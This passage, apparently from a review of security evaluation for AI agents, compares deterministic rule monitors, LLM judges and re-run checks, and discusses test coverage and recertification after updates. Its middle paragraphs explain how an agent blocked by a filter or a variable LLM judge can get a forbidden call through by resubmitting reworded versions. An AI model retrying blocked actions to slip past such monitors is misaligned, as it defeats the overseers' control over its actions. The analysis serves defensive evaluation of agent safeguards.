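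Each security rule in AgentSpy checks a single request to the operating system, such as opening a private key or contacting a host that the task does not need. The same request always gets the same verdict. Bühler and colleagues report that they had no false alarms in 50 harmless runs and detected four of the five categories of attack they tried.

This makes the verdict repeatable, but it doesn't settle how well the rules cover what agents do. The 50 runs are only a sample of agent behaviour, so although they produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Variation in the agent's behaviour also determines which calls reach the rules. Suppose a filter always gives the same verdict on the same command and catches 95% of the ways an agent might write a forbidden one. If the agent tries ten independent versions after being blocked, the chance that at least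 one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

A check that applies to every route and tests the target itself does not depend on a sample for its coverage. For example, changing the wording of a request cannot turn a staging token into a production one. People can also prove what such a check does, as Agenra does for its monitor. Khan proved that a reference design for resuming tasks satisfies a list of rules, and then measured widely used frameworks that break them. A proof about a design is therefore weak evidence about the installed software unless someone has also verified that the software matches the design.

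Checks that use a language model as a judge have both problems, because the judge varies too. Most judges run at temperature 0, which removes sampling randomness but not the differences between servers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but can strongly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge choosing between "allow" and "block" is therefore most likely to change its answer on borderline cases. If a judge allows some harmful call 30% of the time, an agent that submits it three times has a 66% chance of getting it through. Storing the first verdict under the call's canonical form and reusing it prevents this, but also preserves wrong refusals.

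Varying behaviour can affect AgentSentry's results because it compares the action an agent proposed with the one it proposes in a re-run. The action might change because the suspicious instructions are gone or because the model sampled a different token. Zhang and colleagues hold the model's settings fixed between re-runs, but server load can still change a hosted model's output.

### How long a test result lasts

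300 clean runs are evidence about only one combination of model, instructions, harness, tools and surroundings, and any of these can change the next day. Users of LangGraph reported two faults that appeared in its 1.1 releases and were gone by 1.2.9, while two others were present in all five releases that Khan tested. A company that had certified its agent on one release would have had to repeat the tests after changing releases to learn which of these faults affected the agent.

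Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts that raised this as an open problem. They ask, without proposing answers, when a single certification is enough, who should watch for changes in behaviour afterwards, and what evidence should justify recertifying an agent after an update or a new tool.

Repeating a behavioural test hundreds of times can take hours. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, the median run took 103 seconds with GPT-5.6 Terra and 413 with GLM-5.3-Flash. At those speeds, 300 runs of one task would take about 9 and 34 hours respectively if run in sequence, although a developer could run many at once. Detecting a change in the failure rate takes more runs than bounding the rate. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, a developer needs roughly 600 runs of each version for an 80% chance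 of detecting the increase. Checking that a staging token still fails on a production volume takes only one request per release, because the model does not affect the result.
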